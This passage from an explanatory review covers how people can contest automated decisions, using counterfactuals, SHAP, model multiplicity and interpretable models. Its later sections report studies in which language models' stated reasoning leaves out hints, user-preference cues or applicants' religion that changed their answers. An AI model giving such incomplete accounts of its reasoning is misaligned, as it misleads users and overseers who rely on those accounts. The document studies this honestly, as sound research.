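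It is harder to say which answer is wrong. Perhaps the lender should have approved the smaller loan, or perhaps it should refuse the larger one as well. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this problem is general, even when the person's intuition is sound. In their toy example, each applicant has one feature between 0 and 1, the chance of repaying equals that feature, and the cut-off for approval is 0.5. The model's estimate is twice the feature up to 0.5 and then falls back towards zero, so the model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.2 learns that she would have been approved at 0.26. She rightly objects that people so alike should get the same answer, but the model's mistake is the approval at 0.26. Her own chance of repaying is 20%, below the cut-off, so her refusal is correct.

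LIME and anchors have the same problem. For an applicant at 0.6, LIME correctly shows that the model's estimate falls as the feature rises. This is backwards, but the model still decides correctly about everyone within 0.1 of that applicant. For an applicant at 0.55, an anchor might be "approve anyone between 0.25 and 0.75". That conflicts with a sound reason for refusing everyone below 0.5, but the applicant should still get her loan. A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a correct intuition can reach the third level in the table, while LIME can reach only the fourth. Intuitions are also often incorrect. For example, a lender has a good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, however similar they are.

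The proofs show that these conflicts can't establish an error in the applicant's own case. The proofs are less damaging if she only needs grounds to start a review, which is the standard Huang and Grote use. In the German example, at least one of two nearly identical applications, one of them the applicant's, got the wrong answer. That seems a good reason for a loan officer to look at the file. The example is also a little unfair to real lenders, since the tree was right only 68% of the time, while approving everyone in the same data would have been right about 70%.

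### Wrong entries and missing facts

Freiesleben and colleagues then ask what would justify reversing a decision. Their most straightforward answer is a wrong feature value. A lender may have an old job on file, count a debt twice, or hold a court record that belongs to someone with the same name. They want applicants to see the values the lender used and to run the model on a limited number of alternatives, which they call *what-if access*. If an applicant can prove the correct value and entering it changes the model's output, the lender should reverse its decision. This assumes that the model is right when its inputs are right, but the lender can hardly reject that assumption while still using the model.

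Researchers disagree about whether counterfactuals help people find errors in the data used to make decisions about them. Wachter and colleagues think they do. An organisation may hold tens of thousands of items about a person, and a counterfactual that mentions income gives her a reason to check that item first. Huang and Grote think this is inefficient. They imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. If the bank tells her that it would have approved her with a ratio below a certain figure, she can see that her real ratio is already below it. But the bank might give her a counterfactual about her deposit instead. Huang and Grote would have the bank show her the record and ask whether it is right.

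This probably depends on how long the record is. The hiking assistant's four entries fit on a screen, and a user can check them all faster than she can interpret a counterfactual. An assistant that read 10,000 emails before it acted would need to point her to the few that mattered. An anchor might do that better than a single counterfactual. The hiking app's anchor names both "sensitive data" and "third party", while the counterfactual about sensitive data, though true, doesn't mention the incorrect entry.

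Changing either of those two entries alone flips the decision, so Wachter and colleagues' search has no good way to choose between them. If *d* gives less weight to changes in entries that vary a lot, the search will pick whichever of the two varies more in past requests, regardless of which one is wrong.

A decision can also be wrong because the model wasn't given a relevant fact. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts *overruling evidence*. For example, a student accused of cheating may have handwritten notes and a version history that show she wrote the essay herself, but the detection software analyzed only the finished text. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal model with extra features makes, on average, no more normatively incorrect decisions than an ideal model without them, which supports taking the new evidence into account. In practice, the school has no model that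 accepts version histories, so a person has to weigh them.

A counterfactual can help someone see what the model already uses, which they need to know to offer a missing fact. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and that he would not be if he ate meat. The pattern makes sense for most people, because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual gives him a reason to mention his diagnosis, but only if he knows enough about iron and fatigue to see the connection.

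### Equally good models that disagree

The last kind of evidence comes from other models the decision-maker could have used. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines *predictive multiplicity* as the case where models with nearly the same accuracy make different predictions about the same people.

Their simplest example has 100 people and two yes-or-no features, with 25 people in each of the four combinations. Suppose people with exactly one of the features repay and the rest do not. No model that applies a cut-off to a weighted sum of the two features can get all four groups right. The best such models get three groups right, or 75 people. There are four of these models, each wrong about a different group, and any two of them disagree about 50 people. *Discrepancy*, the largest share of answers that could change by switching from one of these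 models to another, is therefore 50%. *Ambiguity*, the share of people who would get a different answer from at least one of the other models, is 100%.

The effect is less extreme in real data, but still large. Using data about rearrests from Broward County, the dataset behind ProPublica's analysis of the COMPAS risk score, Marx and colleagues found a model whose accuracy was within about one percentage point of the best model's but which gave different predictions for 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one model within that margin gave a different prediction. Across eight datasets, this share ranged from 4% to 53%. It can also differ by race. In predictions of violent rearrest, it was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for white people.

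Models that make all the same yes-or-no decisions can still estimate different risks for the same person. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) illustrates this with a person whose estimated risk is 9.3% under one model and 40.0% under another. If a lender uses the estimate to set an interest rate, the choice of model could cost that person a lot of money even when both models would approve the loan.

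Freiesleben and colleagues use such disagreement to calculate a minimum chance of error. Suppose a lender could equally well have ended up with any of 100 models, of which 70 would approve an applicant and 30 would refuse her. If she should get the loan, 30 models are wrong, and if she should not, 70 are, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. The minimum is the smaller of the two shares, so it would be 1% if the models split 99 to 1.

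They count this among the evidence that can overturn a decision, but it looks weaker than a wrong entry. It gives a probability of error without identifying an error, and a lender might reply that it has already accepted some risk of refusing good applicants. The 70 approving models also learned from the same data, so their approvals aren't 70 independent pieces of evidence. A close split still seems a strong reason to have a person look at the case or to give the applicant the benefit of the doubt, an option Marx and colleagues suggest decision-makers consider.

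### Letting people ask their own questions

Huang and Grote borrow the term *explanation hacking* for selecting, from many true counterfactuals, the ones that suit the decision-maker. For example, an employer that rejected a candidate partly because of his race could truthfully tell him that a PhD would have got him an interview.

They think the right counterfactual is most useful in cases of discrimination. "If you had been white, we would have interviewed you" may be enough on its own to demand a review. In other cases, the person needs more evidence. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs where employers screened candidates with personality tests. He could learn from a counterfactual that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would still have to show that his illness lowered the result and that it had little to do with the work.

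A full set of counterfactuals quickly becomes too long to give a reviewer as the number of features grows. A hiring model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were changed. Checking one feature at a time would miss this. Three yes-or-no features that the employer should not use give 7 combinations of changes to check, and ten give 1,023.

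Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people question the model themselves, repeatedly. Behm could ask about the personality test and then about his race, so the employer wouldn't have to guess what he suspected. Decision-makers would have to limit the number of questions, because enough answers can let someone reconstruct the model or infer private facts about others. People may also not know what to ask, so Huang and Grote suggest that *case workers* who know the model and the field help them, much as a doctor asks a patient the right questions about a headache. They acknowledge that this costs more than sending out automatic explanations.

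Questions work best when the user can also see the record. Someone who sees the hiking assistant's four entries needs to ask only whether the answer changes if the recipient is not a third party. Without the record, she might try each entry in turn and learn that two of them matter, but not that the assistant had one of them wrong.

### What an interpretable model adds

The table below shows how each kind of evidence applies to the hiking app's refusal. It also includes a complaint about the rule itself, which Freiesleben and colleagues leave out.

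| Grounds for reversal | What the user needs | The hiking app |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry | The recorded inputs and a re-run | With "third party" corrected, the score rises from 0 to 2 and the assistant grants the request |
| Missing fact | A list of the inputs, and a way to add to them | She is hiking alone and wants friends to be able to find her, but the assistant has no entry for safety |
| Rival models | Their answers on her request | An equally accurate scorecard that takes off 1 point for a third party, instead of 2, gives a score of 1 and grants the request |
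| Bad rule | The rule, or enough questions to work it out | Her earlier permission adds only 1 point |

None of the first three strictly requires an interpretable model. A black box would do if its vendor kept the inputs, let the user change them, and could report what rival models would have predicted. An interpretable model alone would not be enough for the third. Marx and colleagues compared models that were all weighted sums of about 20 features. A patient reader could follow any one of them, but would not learn from it that another model gave a different prediction.

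Court cases seem to support giving reviewers records before explanations. According to *Beyond Explanation* (2026), getting access to evidence was the main obstacle in 75% of 168 lawsuits over algorithmic decisions, while not knowing why the decision was made was the main obstacle in 7%. The 7% figure probably understates the problem, because people who don't know why they were refused are less likely to sue.

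An interpretable model still makes review easier, because the user can see from the scorecard's two negative lines which entries to check before she asks anything. With a black box, she has to find them by changing facts and asking again. If an assistant uses 30 yes-or-no facts, she needs 30 questions to try each one, and another 435 to try every pair in case the answer depends on two errors at once.

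The reviewer also depends less on the vendor when the assistant uses a scorecard. She can redo the sum from a saved page, although she still has to trust that the page shows the scorecard the assistant used. Re-running a model is only informative if it is the version that made the decision, and vendors update their models. Wachter and colleagues therefore say that an organisation must either compute counterfactuals at the time of the decision or keep a copy of the model as it was.

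The case for an interpretable model is strongest in the last row, where the reviewer disagrees with the rule itself. Correcting the record cannot settle that disagreement, so she needs to see how the assistant weighs its inputs. If the record has four yes-or-no entries, she could find out what the assistant would decide in every case by asking 16 questions. With 30 entries, she would need about a billion questions.

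### A user can say what she wanted

Loan applicants rarely reach the top level of contestability, because nobody can observe in advance whether they will repay. A user is in a much better position because her assistant is meant to do what she wants. The normatively correct decision is therefore the one she would have made herself, and she can often say what that is. If the assistant refuses an app access to her location, "I wanted this app to have my location" is enough to reverse the refusal. She does not have to prove an error to a sceptical lender, and even weak evidence, such as an odd counterfactual, is useful if it makes her look again.

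But her answer doesn't correct the entry about the server. The assistant might also wrongly conclude from it, for instance, that she no longer minds sharing sensitive data with third parties. To prevent that, she or the vendor has to find the entry that caused the refusal.

Her stated preference may also rest on her own mistake. Suppose the hiking app's server really did belong to an advertising company. She might still say she wanted the app to have her location, because she believed only the app's maker would receive it. Seeing the entry "third party: yes" would then change her mind, and she would have good reason to let the refusal stand.

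## Tests of whether explanations match the model

Researchers with access to a model can test an explanation by changing the model's inputs or weights and comparing the result with what the explanation implies. These tests don't depend on whether people find the explanation convincing. Many of them test *feature attributions*, which score how much each input contributed to an output. Newer tests examine the reasoning that language models write before they answer.

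### SHAP

Besides LIME's weights, the other popular kind of attribution is SHAP, which *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presented as a common framework for several earlier methods. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players according to what each one adds to the group. The players are the model's inputs, and the payout is the difference between the model's output for a given case and its average output.

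Suppose a black-box assistant gives every request for data a risk score and refuses at 6 or more. It considers only whether the app is open and who receives the data:

| | Third party receives it | App's maker receives it |
|---|---|---|
| **App open** | 6 | 0 |
| **App closed** | 5 | 3 |

An open app asks to send data to a third party. The request scores 6, so the assistant refuses. If the four kinds of request are equally common, the average score is 3.5. SHAP divides the other 2.5 points between the two inputs by revealing them one at a time and recording how the expected score changes.

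- If "open" comes first, the expected score falls from 3.5 to 3, the average of 6 and 0. Adding "third party" then raises it to 6. That is −0.5 for "open" and +3 for "third party".
- If "third party" comes first, the expected score rises from 3.5 to 5.5, and adding "open" raises it to 6. That is +2 for "third party" and +0.5 for "open".

SHAP averages the two orders, which gives "third party" 2.5 points and "open" 0. With more inputs the rule is the same:

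φⱼ = average over all orders of [*v*(inputs up to and including *j*) − *v*(inputs before *j*)]

Here φⱼ is the attribution for input *j*, and *v* is the expected output when only a given set of inputs is known. Twenty inputs have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so software usually estimates the average from a sample of orders.

The 0 next to "open" is the average of a decrease and an equal increase, so a user who sees it would wrongly conclude that "open" made no difference. If she had closed the app, the score would have been 5 and the assistant would have granted the request. *Null importance* (2026) warns about this kind of cancellation, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples in which the only input relevant to a prediction gets an attribution score of 0.

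The designer also has to decide whether *v* accounts for the correlation between the inputs that are still hidden and the known ones. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that some SHAP software ignores this correlation by default because it is difficult to estimate. Only ignoring it guarantees a 0 for an input that the model doesn't use. If *v* accounts for the correlation, SHAP can give credit to race in a model that uses only age and criminal history, which is the same mistake as in the surrogate that included race.

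### What an attribution can tell a user

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) goes beyond single examples and proves a general result about the reliability of attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its numbers add up to the difference between the output and the average output. It is *linear* if, whenever a model only adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the number it would get in a model containing only that input's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients is a method for neural networks that adds up the slope of the output along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

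Suppose an applicant wants to know whether a higher income would raise or lower her score, and she has only the attribution to go by. Let *a* be her chance of being right when the score would rise, and *b* her chance when it would fall, each for the least favourable model of that kind. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

*a* + *b* ≤ 1

whatever rule she uses to read the attribution. She could do as well by tossing a coin, which gives *a* = *b* = ½.

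The proof relies on these attributions comparing her case with others, some of them far from hers. Take a model whose score rises with income around her own income. Changing the model only at distant incomes can give her income any attribution. The same is true of a model whose score falls with income around hers, so two models can have identical attributions even when the correct answers to her question are opposite. This requires a family of models flexible enough to contain both, such as neural networks of reasonable size. It doesn't apply to a plain weighted sum, where the attributions give the right answer.

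The theorem describes the worst case, which might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of curves, *a*·*x*ⁿ − *x* with *a* drawn at random, they prove that the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image datasets, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment, both at predicting which direction of change would raise the output and at identifying the features the output was sensitive to. LIME and the plain slope of the output did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

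SHAP's numbers may still correctly describe how an output came to differ from the average, but people read them as answers to what-if questions. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured survival benefit. Someone contesting a refusal also has a what-if question, and Bilodeau and colleagues' advice amounts to running the model with changed inputs to answer it. They calculate that about 20,000 runs, which a vendor's computer could probably handle, would be enough to check ten features for small effects, catching over 90% of real ones with no false alarms, as long as the output can't change too abruptly.

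### Methods that disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into disagreements between explanation methods. A data scientist described a refused loan for which one explanation counted the applicant's bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another counted it as a reason against.

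Krishna and colleagues measured how much explanation methods disagree by applying six of them, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to the same predictions on four datasets. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, they compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest. Most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten in the same position. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods ranked patches of the image or single pixels. LIME and SHAP ranked patches, and their rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 means the same order. Two other methods ranked pixels, and their correlation was 0.001.

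They also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

LIME and SHAP can disagree without either having miscalculated, since LIME describes the model's behaviour close to the case and SHAP describes the distance from an average. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example, in which a model put a 30-year-old patient's chance of diabetes at 23.5%. SHAP counted the patient's age as raising that figure. The paper's own method, which measures how much knowing the age helps an observer predict the model's output, counted it as lowering the figure. Both could be correct, given what each measures, but a patient who reads only one explanation is unlikely to guess that the other exists.

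Auditors who cannot run a company's model often train a stand-in on the company's published outputs and explain the stand-in instead, so their explanation may depend on which stand-in they use. Rawal and colleagues repeated a news outlet's audit of Amazon's product rankings with several stand-ins, all between 69% and 72% accurate, and SHAP's list of important features changed from one to another. They also confirm that an owner can build a model that relies on race or sex but whose LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless.

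### Saliency maps of random networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a simple test to detect saliency maps unrelated to what a network learned. Everything the network learned is stored in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers erases that learning and should change the map.

The researchers randomized Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, one layer at a time from the output backwards. For a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same even when every layer was random. Maps of the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the output, did change. The signs of the values in the Integrated Gradients maps were scrambled almost at once, but a viewer could still make out the bird and might well have thought the map was a good one.

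In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a handwritten 0 might carry the label 7. A network can memorise such labels without learning what a 0 looks like. The guided backpropagation map still highlighted most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, a basic image filter that does not use the network, produces very similar pictures.

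Guided backpropagation was probably judged too harshly. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test result depends on the images used. It used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in these images, and its maps did look different for a random network. Passing the test doesn't show that a map is correct, since a map can change with the weights and still be wrong, and nobody has a correct map to compare it with.

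### Hints and stated reasoning

Language models can explain themselves in words, and many now write out a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer. Because it comes first, it could be part of the actual working instead of a story added afterwards. Researchers check this with a hint test:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a cue that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
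3. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the cue.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the idea of testing explanations with cues to Turpin and colleagues in 2023. Their cues included patterns in the position of the correct answers and suggestions from a supposed expert. Models followed the cues without mentioning them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of cue on models trained to reason at length. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

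Young ran a similar test with 498 questions on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The cues changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases. The table shows results for five of the models. The figures in the first column come from a language model's judgments, and those in the other two columns come from a cruder keyword search.

| Model | Reasoning acknowledges the cue | Keyword in the reasoning | Keyword in the final answer |
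|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored almost twice as high as in Chen and colleagues' test. Young suggests that the new cues were more explicit, that the judge used a looser standard for acknowledgment, and that the model itself may have changed. Changing the scoring procedure moved Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3% to 98.9%. So these percentages are more useful for comparing models within one study than for measuring how honest any model is.

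The rate also varied with the kind of cue. The reasoning acknowledged the cue 79.4% of the time when it was supposedly stolen from the answer key, but 35.5% of the time when it was a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

The last column may matter most to a user, who may see only the final answer. Young thinks the models suppress in their answers what they recognised in their reasoning. But they may leave it out only because answers to multiple-choice questions are short and omit most things. Either way, someone reading only GPT-OSS-120B's answers would not have learned about the cue.

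Hint tests show that stated reasoning can omit something that changed the answer. They can't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because researchers choose the cues and count only the cases in which a cue worked. They also don't measure whether the omission would have mattered to anyone checking the answer.

### Preferences that an assistant finds in email

A personal assistant gets much of its information from the user's messages and files, whereas most hint tests put the cue in the question. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this makes a difference. In one scenario, a user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model can tell the user's politics from a cue, either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, notes or browser history. The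 researchers put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as if the model had looked it up.

The study tested 15 open-weight models, including recent large ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. It counted how many of the answers that took the user's side came with reasoning that stated a decision to adapt to the user. Such reasoning was less common in every model when the cue came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Such reasoning was also less common in every model when the model had to infer the preference from raw material than when it read a summary.

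The measure is stricter than in a hint test, since mentioning the user's politics isn't enough. It may also count some answers that the user's politics didn't influence. Each scenario had two sides, and 43% to 58% of answers took the one the user preferred, so some probably matched by coincidence and had no adaptation to report. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping only scenarios in which the model took no firm position without the cue. But if cues from tools have less influence, coincidences would make up a larger share of the matching answers, which could explain part of the gap.

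Asking for better reasoning helped only some models. Gema and colleagues told the models to name the source of every relevant fact and say how it shaped the answer. With this instruction, the gap in unstated adaptation between cues from tools and cues in the user's message narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For some of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models' reasoning acknowledged cues in the user's message less openly.

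Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, also read the conversations and rated how far each answer was adapted to the user. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Access to the reasoning improved its score by 0.01 to 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, but made no detectable difference when the cue came from a tool. A weaker reader, GPT-4o-mini, gained slightly more from the reasoning, and did so in both settings. The reasoning may therefore add little for a reader that can already work out most of it from the question and the answer.

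### Loan decisions with unmentioned causes

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on tasks closer to real decisions, which were screening job candidates, loan applications and university applicants. They produced two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's gender or how formally the application was written. They looked for differences that shifted decisions in one direction more often than chance would, but that the models' reasoning cited in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

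Claude Sonnet 4 received pairs of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, it rejected one version, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Its reasoning didn't mention religion in either case. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the pairs with different decisions.

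Most of the effects were about this small. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women by roughly 3 to 5 points, and five favoured applicants with names associated with Black Americans. Grok 4.1 Fast had fewer unmentioned factors than the others, largely because it mentioned demographics so often in its reasoning.

This is good evidence that a reason can be accurate and relevant and still not explain the decision. The debt ratio was on the application, and a reviewer who checked it would have found it correct, but she could not have seen from one decision that the model treated the same ratio differently in another. A single changed pair is weak evidence that religion made the difference for that applicant, because the model may sometimes change its answer for no particular reason. The main evidence is the imbalance over many pairs. Another language model wrote the altered applications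 and may have changed more than it was supposed to, although Arcuschin and colleagues filtered out 42% of the proposed factors to limit this.

### When written reasoning is more reliable

Incomplete reasoning can still help someone find mistakes. Young reports an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought may be highly informative for monitoring even if it doesn't mirror everything the model computed. If the hiking assistant's reasoning includes "the server belongs to a third party, so refuse", the user can check that statement and discover that it is false, even if the reasoning left out something else. But if the reasoning doesn't mention, say, her earlier permission, she can't infer that the permission played no part.

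*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 which found that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. This helps explain the results of the hint tests, since a model can copy a suggested answer without working anything out. In a long calculation, however, the model may have to write down intermediate results in order to use them.

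*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise links the role of the reasoning to the difficulty of the task. It inserts errors into the reasoning and checks whether they affect what the model writes next. If the model reaches the same answer regardless, the answer didn't depend on the written steps. The paper also cites several studies in which models trained to reason were more faithful than other models, though far from perfect. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* describes work by Boppana and colleagues (2026) in which models went on writing long after they had settled on an answer, so the length of the reasoning is not a reliable sign that the answer depends on it.

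Many everyday permission decisions are easy. A language model could probably refuse an app's request without writing any reasoning, so by this account the reasons it gives for refusing would be among its less reliable ones. The reasoning it writes when planning a complicated trip, with prices and connections to compare, might be more reliable.

### Looking inside the network

If stated reasoning leaves out a factor, researchers may still be able to find it in the network's internal activity. Arcuschin and colleagues, who tested models' hiring decisions, cite a 2025 study of comparable decisions in which Karvonen and Marks found that models' internal representations of demographics caused similar biases. Young mentions other researchers who looked inside networks for information about whether an answer was correct when the written reasoning left it out.

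These findings answer questions that researchers already had in mind, such as whether a model's representation of an applicant's race affects its decisions. A user with one unexplained refusal needs a list of whatever produced it, which is harder to provide. Some tools split a network's activity into simpler features that could be listed, but they only approximate that activity, as the 2026 survey of interpretable language models pointed out. Such a list therefore has the same weakness as a surrogate and would need its own tests.

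The user also can't run these tools herself on most commercial assistants. The tools need the network's weights, and Rawal and colleagues note that many companies let outsiders send questions to a model but don't release its weights. She would have to rely on the vendor to examine the network and report the results. For a single refusal, the vendor would usually find it easier to re-run the request with one entry changed.

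## Comparisons of accuracy between interpretable and black-box models

A vendor might prefer a black box to a scorecard, even if the scorecard is easier to check, because it expects the black box to make fewer mistakes. A user might agree if the difference were large, since she is harmed by each mistake. The size of the difference depends mostly on the data. It is close to zero on some tabular datasets, but the newest black boxes are more accurate on many others, and no interpretable model is nearly as accurate on text and images.

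### COMPAS and a list of four rules

The best-known comparison involves COMPAS, a risk score for rearrest whose formula is secret. The CORELS algorithm, which searches for the best short rule list, found the following rule list in records from Broward County. Its age brackets differ from those in the three-rule version that Rudin quotes.

1. If the person is 23 to 25 and has two or three earlier offences, predict arrest within two years.
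2. Otherwise, if the person is 18 to 20, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person is male and 21 or 22, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict arrest.
5. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

According to *Learning certifiably optimal rule lists for categorical data* (2019), a blog post about the research, CORELS lists predicted correctly for 66.5% of people in test data on average, and COMPAS for 66.0%. Both figures had a standard deviation of almost two percentage points, so the half-point difference means little.

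Dressel and Farid (2018) found in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* that a weighted sum of two features, age and number of earlier convictions, was nearly equivalent to COMPAS with its 137 features. They also found that people with little or no criminal justice expertise predicted rearrest as well as COMPAS did. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports a repeat of this experiment with nearly the same result under similar conditions, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The results on other datasets don't undermine the two-feature result, but they suggest that findings from one county's records may not generalise.

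COMPAS is also a weak benchmark, since experts designed it by hand. A short list of rules that matches its accuracy shows that courts gain no accuracy from its secrecy, but a black-box model trained on the same records might still do better than both. Researchers have tested this on several datasets, including Broward County's, and found that interpretable models predicted rearrest as accurately as black-box models.

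### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were their most accurate models. A less accurate system, which learned readable rules, produced the rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate to below average. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent these patients home without that care.

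*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes this case and explains why the group rejected the neural networks. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, which they knew how to correct, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to predict a lower risk from pneumonia for them. The group chose logistic regression, a weighted sum in which the asthma pattern was a single weight that anyone could see and change.

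In 2015, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the records of 14,199 of these patients with an additive model that included ten two-input terms. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The additive model with pairs scored 0.858, against 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest (both black boxes made of many trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the interpretable additive model roughly matched the network.

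The new model also learned the asthma pattern, but the pattern was visible because an additive model has a separate graph for each input, and the asthma graph showed a score below zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts every patient at −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. One patient's age and test results add 0.6, and her asthma subtracts 0.3. The total of −1.9 corresponds to a risk of 13%, so a hospital that admits patients above 15% would send her home. If a doctor sets the asthma graph to zero, the total becomes −1.6, the risk rises to 17%, and the hospital admits her. The doctor could also redraw the graph so that asthma adds to the risk. Because the designers centre every graph on an average score of zero, removing one doesn't systematically raise or lower predictions.

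The other graphs showed problems that the 1990s group had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because such patients got earlier and more aggressive care. The heart rate graph had an odd shape because the records contained no rates between 40 and 120, which staff had apparently treated as normal and entered as 0.

This kind of repair has limits. Someone with medical knowledge has to notice that a graph is wrong. Inputs also overlap, and Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing one and retraining would change the graphs of others. If a developer deleted the asthma column and retrained, the graph for wheezing might pick up part of the same pattern. A model can also have too many graphs for anyone to check. For a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the additive model scored 0.783,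 practically the same as boosted trees, but had more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues instead sorted the terms by how much each added to one patient's risk. For a patient with a 93% predicted risk, the two that added most were 40 hospital stays in total and 19 in the past year.

A privacy assistant could learn a misleading rule in the same way. Suppose a user always checks what a banking app collects before responding to its requests, and nearly always grants them. Her history records the grants but not the checks. An assistant trained on it would learn that banking apps are safe and would approve the next one without the check that made her choices safe.

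### The Rashomon set

Rearrests and pneumonia deaths are hard for any model to predict, and this may be why simple models do so well on them. The argument starts from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman in 2001 that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define the *Rashomon set* as

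*R*(*F*, θ) = all *f* in *F* with *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f̂*) + θ

*F* is a family of models, *L*(*f*) is the share of training examples that *f* gets wrong, *f̂* is the best model in the family, and θ is a tolerance. If the best model gets 30% of the training examples wrong and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model in *F* that gets 31% or fewer wrong. These models can make different predictions for the same person, so a refused applicant has grounds to ask about the other models in the set.

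Noise can bring a simpler model into the set. Suppose a user has answered 1,000 requests for data. She grants a request if the app needs the data, except in 20 cases where she objects to the recipient. A rule that includes this exception predicts all 1,000 answers correctly. A simpler rule, "grant if the app needs the data", predicts 980 correctly, so its error is 2% and it falls outside a set with θ = 0.01. Now suppose she answers in a hurry and taps the wrong button 30% of the time, equally often in both kinds of case. The full rule now does not match 300 of her answers. The simpler rule misses 30% of the 980 and 70% of the 20, or 308. The errors are 30.0% and 30.8%, which differ by less than θ, so the simpler rule is in the set.

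Semenova and colleagues describe a longer route from noise to simple models:

1. Noise in the outcomes makes a model's errors vary more.
2. Models that look good on the training records therefore tend to do worse on new ones.
3. A careful developer notices this when she tests on records she has held back, and she switches to a simpler family. When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, this kind of testing selected shallower decision trees.
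4. Good models make up a larger fraction of a simpler family. The researchers found this in 19 datasets, and they prove it for decision trees under certain assumptions.
5. With so many good models, some are probably simpler still. Three of the same researchers had argued this in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019).

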